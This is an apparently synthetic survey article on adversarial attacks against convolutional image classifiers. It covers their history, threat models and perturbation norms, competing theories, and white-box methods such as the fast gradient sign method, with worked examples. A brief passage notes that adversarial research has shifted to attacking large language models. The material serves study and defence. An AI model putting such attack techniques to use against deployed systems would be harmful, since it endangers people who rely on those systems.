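# Adversarial attacks on convolutional neural networks as a research area in deep learning security

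## Convolutional networks, adversarial examples and the start of the research area

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that classifies images. It slides small learned filters over an image, layer by layer, and outputs a score for each class. An adversarial attack on a CNN is a deliberate change to an image, usually a slight one, that makes the network misclassify it. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example and the change itself a perturbation. These attacks and the defences against them are a research area within deep learning security, the study of how neural networks behave when someone is trying to make them fail.

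Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, date the rise of deep learning in image recognition to 2012, when Krizhevsky and colleagues showed that a CNN could perform well on a very large recognition task. Their network, AlexNet, sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Other researchers had attacked it by the end of 2013.

### What a CNN computes, and its two gradients

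AlexNet is a useful example because *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) both attacks it and lists its layers. An image enters the network as a grid of numbers from 0 to 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight in the filter and adds up the products. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until it has a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. The function max(0, z) replaces negative results with zero. Later layers do the same to the maps from the layer before them, and pooling layers between them shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

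Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, follow the five convolutional layers. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to one. The convolutional layers have relatively few weights because they reuse each filter across the whole image. Based on the listed layer sizes, the first convolutional layer has 34,848 weights, while the first fully connected layer has about 37.7 million.

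Training adjusts these weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Reducing the loss requires its gradient, a list of slopes that show how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each of a set of numbers. Back-propagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards, from the loss through the last layer to the first.

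The same backward pass can yield two different gradients, depending on which numbers are free to change. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Accelerator for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Neural Networks*, who designed a chip to generate attacks, separate three computations:

- Forward propagation carries the image through the layers to the scores and the loss.
- Error propagation carries the error back, layer by layer.
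- The weight computation combines the error at each layer with that layer's input, and so gives the gradient for the weights.

Each training step runs a forward pass, back-propagates the error, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little way against that gradient. An attack step also uses one forward pass and one back-propagation, but it skips the weight gradients and carries the error past the first layer to the image. This gives the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which the attack uses to change the image while the weights stay fixed.

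A network with two inputs and one output illustrates the difference between the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the input. Its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals 1.3 for weights (3, −1) and inputs (0.5, 0.2). The gradient of s with respect to the weights is the input, (0.5, 0.2), and the gradient with respect to the input is the weights, (3, −1). An attacker can therefore increase the score by raising x₁ and lowering x₂, and changing each by 0.01 adds 0.04. In a deep network the input gradient is no longer just the weights, but back-propagation still computes it, using no more computation than part of an ordinary training step.

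### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues began from an assumption that most people in computer vision shared. If a network classifies a photograph correctly, it should also classify correctly any image that lies very close to that photograph, because a change too small to see does not turn one object into another. They tested the assumption by searching for the closest image to which a network gives some chosen wrong label. For an image x with m pixel values, a network f and a chosen label l, they posed this problem:

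minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the perturbation and ‖r‖₂ its ordinary Euclidean length. The first condition demands the chosen label, and the second keeps every pixel value within the legal range. If l is already the network's label for x, the answer is r = 0. In every other case the problem is hard, since the label f(x + r) jumps from one class to another and offers no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the first condition with the loss, which does have a slope:

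minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

They solved this version with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation method, in a form that keeps pixel values within their bounds. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. A high value of c keeps r small, perhaps too small to reach the label l, and a low value allows a larger r. They then searched over c for the smallest perturbation that still produces l. This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation, and a closer adversarial example may exist.

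The search succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried. They made AlexNet classify images of various objects as "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples. If that figure is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, the measure they define for their other experiments, it amounts to less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They chose the printed images at random. They also attacked a network of about one billion parameters that other researchers had trained on images from YouTube, and stopped a car detector built on it from recognising cars.

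Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations did. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the classifier still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size, which is why ordinary testing with noisy images had not revealed the weakness.

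Another surprising finding in the paper was that adversarial examples often transferred, meaning that an example made on one network also worked on another. The evidence was narrower than later summaries suggest. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks, none of them convolutional. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third with the same layer sizes as one of these on the second half. Examples made on one of the first two networks raised the other's error to 26.2%, but the third network's to only 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size gave an error of 2.4%. With perturbations enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while equally large noise still caused less than 3%. Transfer was therefore far above chance, but it depended heavily on the size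 of the perturbation. For CNNs, the paper reported only a first impression from AlexNet that examples might transfer in the same way.

The 2013 paper gave no confidence figures, although accounts of the discovery, including Akhtar and Mian's, usually say that the networks were highly confident in their wrong answers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported such figures a year later for a convolutional network attacked on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 87.15% of the adversarial examples and assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The attack could change each pixel value by 0.1, which is not a tiny amount given that the standard deviation of the data was about 0.5. Even so, the result showed that users cannot screen out these errors simply by discarding answers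 about which the network is unsure, because it can assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

Security researchers had already encountered the problem with simpler classifiers. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to evade detectors of malicious PDF files. Many papers on deep networks date the start of the research area to 2014. Biggio and Roli say this date is wrong and complain that later researchers kept rediscovering what earlier ones already knew.

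### Threat models and perturbation budgets

CNN researchers also took from older security work the practice of stating a threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can do. Without it, two reported success rates cannot be compared, because one attacker may have had the network's weights and the other only a camera.

Most descriptions of an attack start with what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and the weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient directly. This is the harshest test, so it suits a designer who wants to know the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights and works from the network's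 outputs, or from a different network in the hope that the attack will transfer. Some authors put attackers who know the architecture but not the weights in a separate class, but Akhtar and Mian count them as black-box, which is simpler. Biggio and Roli point out that every attacker knows something. For example, anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training images showed animals.

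A targeted attack aims to produce one particular wrong label, as in the ostrich experiment. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it is easier. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks on a particular user or set of samples, so the word's meaning varies between papers.) Both targeted and untargeted attacks change the input after training has ended. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.

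The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Many later studies fix the budget in advance and measure how much harm an attack can do within it. A perturbation's size depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. Three norms are common, and they rank perturbations very differently. The table compares two changes to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each.

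| Norm | What it measures | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 1,024 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the whole change | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L∞ (L-infinity) | Largest change to any single value | 0.031 | 1 |

An L∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for this dataset, allows the faint change to the whole image but not the single white dot. An L0 budget of one pixel does the reverse. Under the L2 norm, the two changes are almost the same size. Researchers have built attacks for all three norms, including one by Su and colleagues that changes a single pixel.

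None of the norms measures what a person sees. A budget exists because without one the task is trivial, since anybody can make a network output "dog" by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe robustness within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for security. Failure at 8/255 certainly shows that a network is fragile, but a network that withstands attacks at that budget may still fail on a rotated image or on a sticker that covers a small part of the scene.

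The threat model must also specify whether the attacker has digital or physical access. An attacker with digital access sets the exact numbers that enter the network. Physical access only allows the attacker to alter an object in front of the camera, and distance, lighting and the camera itself change the perturbation before it reaches the network. Akhtar and Mian similarly divide the attack literature into attacks in "laboratory settings" and attacks in real-world conditions, and most of the methods they review belong to the first group.

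### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks and budget. Suppose a network gets 9,500 of 10,000 clean test images right, and an attack finds a working perturbation within the budget for 5,000 of those 9,500. The network's robust accuracy against that attack is 45%.

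Ideally, robust accuracy would count only images that keep their correct label under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the ideal one. A better attack can lower it, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and budget. For the defence of Madry and colleagues, Akhtar and Mian quote 89% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and 45% on CIFAR at 8/255. Accuracy is lower on CIFAR despite the smaller budget because colour photographs are much harder to protect than black-and-white digits.

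Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against increasing attack strength instead of reporting a single number. They compare two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is slightly more accurate on clean data but loses accuracy faster as the perturbations grow. Someone choosing by clean accuracy alone would pick this less robust classifier.

### Why researchers took the subject up

Akhtar and Mian describe their survey as the first comprehensive one on attacks against deep learning in computer vision, and it is a good source on what motivated researchers at the time. It covers attacks in the laboratory and in real-world conditions, competing explanations for them, and defences. It groups the defences into those that change the training or the input, those that change the network, and those that change something outside the network.

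Akhtar and Mian attribute the wide interest first to the way adversarial examples contradicted a belief in computer vision. Researchers were coming to think that deep networks learn features that place similar-looking images close together, and engineers compared images by the distance between their features. Yet two images that no person could tell apart ended up in different classes. Goodfellow and colleagues more harshly compared what the classifiers had built to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural images but exposed as a front on unlikely ones. This was reason enough for scientists to study adversarial examples, whether or not criminals ever used them.

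The practical motive for this research was the growing use of CNNs where a wrong answer can hurt someone. Akhtar and Mian's survey lists self-driving cars, surveillance, drones, cash machines with facial recognition and mobile phones with face unlocking. These examples show what was at stake but not how likely an attack was, and the real-world attacks in the survey are researchers' own demonstrations.

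Adversarial examples also became easier to produce. Szegedy and colleagues had to run a full optimisation for each image, but the method that Goodfellow and colleagues published a year later needs only one attack step. Shared software then removed most of the programming. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a package in which the user calls a ready-made function, sets ε and receives the adversarial example. A student with a trained network and an ordinary graphics card could now test or break a defence within an afternoon. Both attackers and defenders could use such a tool, but defenders needed it more regularly because adversarial training, in which a network trains on examples generated against it, requires a very large number of these examples.

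### From an emerging topic to an old problem

Published counts of papers differ in what they include, but they clearly show growth. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the preprint server arXiv in the two years before they wrote, or roughly 75 a year. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who has broken many published defences, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. On a page last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) said the list had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university has continued the list, adding 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, about eight a day.

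The recent totals overstate the work on CNNs. The Waseda group selects papers with an automatic classifier trained on Carlini's list, and the 226 papers it found for August 2026 include many on language models, poisoned training data and malware detection, as well as attacks on image classifiers. The totals do not include a separate count of papers that concern only CNNs.

In the conclusion of their 2019 paper, Guo and colleagues call adversarial attacks on CNNs "an emerging topic". The area was still growing, since most of the papers now on the lists had yet to appear, but it was no longer new. The work on spam filters was already fifteen years old, and the paper by Szegedy and colleagues was six. In 2026, "emerging" no longer fits either the area's growth or its age.

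Rando, Carlini and colleagues argue in their position paper that research on adversarial machine learning has since turned to large language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Attackers of image classifiers aimed for a misclassification, the limit on the perturbation was a number such as 8/255, and anyone could measure the outcome on a test set. Attackers could also use gradients to find strong perturbations automatically. With language models, researchers must first agree on what counts as a harmful answer, the attacker may write anything, and people still find better attacks by hand than programs find by optimisation. Yet even robustness to small perturbations of an image, a simpler problem, remains in their words "largely unsolved" after a decade of effort, and many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

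In their position paper, Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. One is that the small-perturbation problem was always a stand-in for real security, and that the field has done well to move on to attacks that happen in practice. Rando and colleagues agree that such attacks deserve study where the harm is clear. For scientific understanding, however, they prefer problems with exact definitions, because researchers can use them to compare methods and tell whether a defence has improved. They doubt that a field that cannot make progress on these problems will manage vaguer ones.

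## Theory: why a small change to an image can change the answer

Even when a network classifies nearly all its test images correctly, a very small change to almost any of them can produce a wrong answer, yet random noise of the same size rarely does. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the misclassified images lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers, and that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks made such pockets possible. Four other explanations soon competed with this one, and a fifth appeared in March 2026. At best, a theory of this kind can show that a certain type of classifier will have adversarial examples, but not that anyone will use them, because that depends on attackers' goals and access, which the theory does not model.

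### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the networks are too linear, not too non-linear. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score for an image x is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. As with the two-input network earlier, the attacker moves each value up or down according to the sign of its weight, here by the full ε that the budget allows. This perturbation is η = ε·sign(w), and it shifts the score by

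w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If there are n inputs and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the shift is εmn. The shift grows with n, while the largest change to any single input stays at ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255. The aligned perturbation then shifts the score by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The aligned shift is about 55 times this standard deviation, even though both perturbations change every value by the same amount.

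Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. It also worked poorly as a defence when Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. Networks trained with two types of noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same kind of attack to work. Designers choose functions such as max(0, z), which passes positive values on unchanged, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. An attacker can therefore use the gradient of the loss in place of the weights w and take a single step, which is the fast gradient sign method. Akhtar and Mian note that most researchers at the time considered deep networks highly non-linear, so the success of such a simple attack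 was evidence for the argument.

The linear account may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an image in a direction that causes errors in one network tends to cause errors in another. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a radial basis function network, which gives a high output only near a stored centre, did so 54.3% of the time. The radial basis function network's confidence was 1.2% on adversarial examples it misclassified, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, it generalises poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well.

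Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w·x grows with n as well as the shift, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and an attack that succeeded on 99% of the test digits needed a change of about 0.16 per pixel for both, so having fifty times as many inputs did not make the classifier more fragile. The objection is weaker where the signs of the weights have little to do with the image, since the score then grows only with the square root of n. This experiment could not test that case because enlarging an image mostly repeats what is already in it.

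Their second, simpler counterexample uses two classes of images. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. To change its answer, an attacker must turn the right half from black to white, which produces a genuine member of the other class. The classifier is linear and the images have 10,000 pixels, yet it has no adversarial examples, so linearity and many inputs are not sufficient to produce them.

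*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly on deep networks. A network built from functions such as max(0, z) divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the tests, they lay in different regions, and the path towards the adversarial example crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation but not a looser one, because a score's slope can change many times while the score still rises overall in the direction of the gradient at the original image.

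### A boundary that runs close to the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different explanation, in which natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. The boundary between two classes has to cross the sheet in the right place, but the training data hardly constrain its angle. If the boundary lies almost parallel to the sheet, it still separates the images correctly, but it passes just above or below every image, so a small step off the sheet can cross it. Random noise seldom does, because in a space of many dimensions very little of the noise points toward the boundary.

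The boundary of a linear classifier can move much closer to the data while barely changing how the data is classified. In one example, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points. The same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the centre of each class.

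Their experiments tie the tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier fits chance details of its training images. They trained linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, and measured how far each boundary tilted from the one midway between the average 3 and the average 7. The tilt was about 5% of a right angle under the heaviest penalty and 92% under the lightest, where errors on new images had also begun to rise. The perturbations that made the overfitted classifiers misclassify images were faint and looked like noise, as with deep networks.

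Another of Tanay and Griffin's results complicates this reading. After they rescaled the pixels to have equal variance, the best classifier had a slightly lower test error, 1.2%, but its boundary tilted by 95% of a right angle. Good accuracy on new images therefore did not mean that the boundary was safe. They only hypothesise that their account extends to deep networks, and say they do not know whether anyone can regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

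### Useful features that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the fragile directions come from features that help to classify ordinary images, rather than from accidents of training. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it helps to predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. Some features are useful but not robust, which means a small perturbation can reverse them. A network will still use these features because training rewards only accuracy.

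They tested this by relabelling a dataset:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They perturbed each training image slightly until that network assigned it to another class, for instance turning a dog into a "cat".
3. They gave the image the new label, so that to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

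When the wrong labels were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes and 95.3% for an ordinary network. The perturbations might have added some robust features that helped the new network. A second version therefore gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained information about the classes that also applied to images neither network had trained on.

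In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network had 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 85.4% compared with 95.3%. Both networks were trained with the same method, so the difference came from the data.

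The experiments show that non-robust features are one cause, but Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

### Distances in many dimensions

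In the fourth account, a small error rate is enough to make a network vulnerable. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) replaced images with points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A network had to classify each point by its sphere. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that could move points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

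Gilmer and colleagues proved that for this dataset the errors have to be close. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The arrangement that keeps errors as far away as possible is a single cap around one pole. In many dimensions almost the whole surface of a sphere lies near its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface must reach nearly that far. In 3,072 dimensions the bound for a 1% error rate is about 0.04, on a sphere of radius 1. The result holds for any model, however it was trained. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) reached a similar conclusion for any class that takes up enough of the space, first on a sphere and then for images with pixel values between 0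 and 1.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so Gilmer and colleagues checked how much this matters on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered about 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary CNN with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry alone would have allowed errors about five times as far away, so something else made this network fragile. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that concentration in high dimensions probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that concentration also does not explain why a single gradient step finds them so easily.

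### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts of Tanay and Griffin and of Ilyas and colleagues differ most sharply on overfitting. If the fragile directions were accidents of one training set, a network trained only on perturbations should fail on new images, but in the relabelling experiment it did not. The accounts are otherwise close, since both place the weakness in directions along which the data vary little. In a simplified model with two bell-shaped clouds of data, Ilyas and colleagues proved that vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions. A boundary may tilt along a direction with little variation because that direction helps to tell the classes apart.

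The accounts also differ on where adversarial examples lie. Tanay and Griffin place them off the manifold of natural images, but the attack on the two spheres found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, so boundary tilting cannot explain every adversarial example.

The proposed remedies differ as well. The remedy is a less linear network under the linear account, better regularisation under the boundary tilting account, and training that penalises fragile features under the features account. On the spheres, the only remedy is a lower error rate. Adversarial training has made networks more robust without reducing their test error, and Gilmer and colleagues accept this as evidence that their bound is not the limit in practice. More than one explanation may be correct, since a network can have fragile features and blind spots at the same time.

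### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for the explanation in the network rather than the data. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually a probability above 90%. For "cat", this includes photographs of cats, but also every other grid of pixel values that the network labels "cat" with the same confidence.

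They sampled the set by starting from an image of pure random noise and computing the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" with respect to the pixels. They moved the image a little way along the gradient, returned any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit, and repeated this until the probability passed 90%. Up to a million such images gave an estimate of the set's dimension. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

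(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3.

For an undefended CNN on CIFAR-10, with 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, whose images are larger, an undefended CNN had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently labels as cats an enormous number of images in which no person would see a cat.

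Salvatore and colleagues propose this as the origin of adversarial examples. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image, including all the photographs of dogs. To make the idea exact they replaced the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

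(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6. The first term adds this up over the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second term covers the other d directions, where the ellipsoid's own size reduces the distance. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509. With d = 3,060 it is 2. In their numerical example the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

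A squared distance of 50 is still too large for a normal attack, because shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The ellipsoid therefore reproduces the direction of the effect, but it does not predict that an attack within the usual size limit will succeed.

They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. Random starting images lay further from low-dimensional manifolds, at squared distances of about 600, and the distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Most samples looked like noise, but in the most robust networks a few classes with low dimensions, between 80 and 140, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer.

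This is a correlation across trained networks that differed in architecture, training method and data. Nobody lowered the dimension of one network while keeping everything else the same and then attacked it. Adversarial training could raise robustness and lower the dimension without one causing the other. The causal argument relies on the ellipsoid, which is much simpler than any set a real network produces.

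The sampling method also explains part of the link between short distances and high dimensions. Every sample starts as noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the finished sample is still almost entirely noise, and the measured dimension stays close to the maximum. One network's results also fit poorly with the claim that robustness requires a low dimension. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, although the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

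Salvatore and colleagues think the features explanation is incomplete, because robust networks compress the whole perceptual manifold instead of just ignoring certain features. But a network that ignores enough features will also respond to fewer directions, so their measurements do not clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

### Is convolution to blame?

None of the five accounts depends on convolution. Several of the experiments used networks without convolutional layers, including the two-sphere networks and the small MNIST networks of 2013. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* proves that one gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights, so the weakness can arise without convolution or even training.

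Salvatore and colleagues provide evidence from CLIP, a large modern model that OpenAI trained to match images with written descriptions. They used the ViT-B/32 version of its image encoder, a transformer that cuts the image into square patches and relates them through attention instead of convolution. They redefined the perceptual manifold as all images whose similarity to a given text is at least 0.6. For "a photo of a bedroom" and similar descriptions, the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528, while natural images of such scenes had about 20. A string of meaningless letters gave much the same result.

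The threshold of 0.6 is very strict, since natural images typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description of their content. The sampled set therefore leaves out most real photographs of bedrooms, and its dimension cannot be compared directly with the CNN figures. Salvatore and colleagues also did not measure CLIP's robust accuracy, although Fort had shown in 2021 that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Together these results make it very unlikely that convolution is the cause, but they do not show whether it makes a network somewhat more or less fragile. Testing that would require comparing a CNN and a transformer with the same data, training and attacks.

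## Laboratory attacks with full knowledge of the network

Anyone who has a network's architecture and weights can follow the input gradient towards a misclassification. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) rank attackers by five levels of knowledge and show that the architecture and weights are enough for an attack, without the training data or the training algorithm.

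In a white-box experiment, researchers have a complete copy of the network and write exact pixel values into its input. This measures the network's weakness in the worst case. It doesn't address how an attacker would get the weights or, if the images come from a camera, how the altered pixel values would reach the network. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) say they assumed full knowledge mainly so they could use one network in all their experiments.

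### One step

The fast gradient sign method, which needs only one attack step, is the cheapest of these attacks. It computes

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the pixel values. Every pixel value moves by the whole budget ε in the direction that raises the loss.

A linear classifier with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose its weights are (2, −1, 3) and its bias, a constant added to the score, is −1. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), which belongs to class A, the score is

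2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.2

and the classifier is right. To raise the loss the attacker must lower the score, which means lowering the inputs with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight. With ε = 0.05 the image becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.15), and the score is

2 × 0.45 − 1 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.15 − 1 = −0.1

The classifier now outputs B. No input changed by more than 0.05, but the score fell by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3. With ε = 0.03, the score would have fallen by only 0.18, and the attack would have failed.

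Against a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging perturbation within a given L∞ limit. It raised the error rate of a linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a quarter of the full brightness range, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white. For a deep network the method is only an approximation, but it often works. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report that it reduced the accuracy of a small CNN on MNIST from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3.

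The formula can push a pixel value below black or above white. The software described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* has an option that clips such values to the valid range.

### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues extended the method by repeating it with a smaller step. In their basic iterative method the attack starts at x₀ = x and computes

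xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attack computes a new gradient at each image xₖ. The Clip function moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the legal range, to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel value is 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and ε is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to let the image reach the ε limit while keeping the computation manageable.

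"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared one-step and iterative attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a pre-trained Inception v3 network. Even at the smallest perturbation budgets (ε), the one-step attack halved the share of images that the network classified correctly. Increasing ε had little further effect until it passed 32, and accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The iterative attack made much finer perturbations and produced better adversarial images at every budget below 48.

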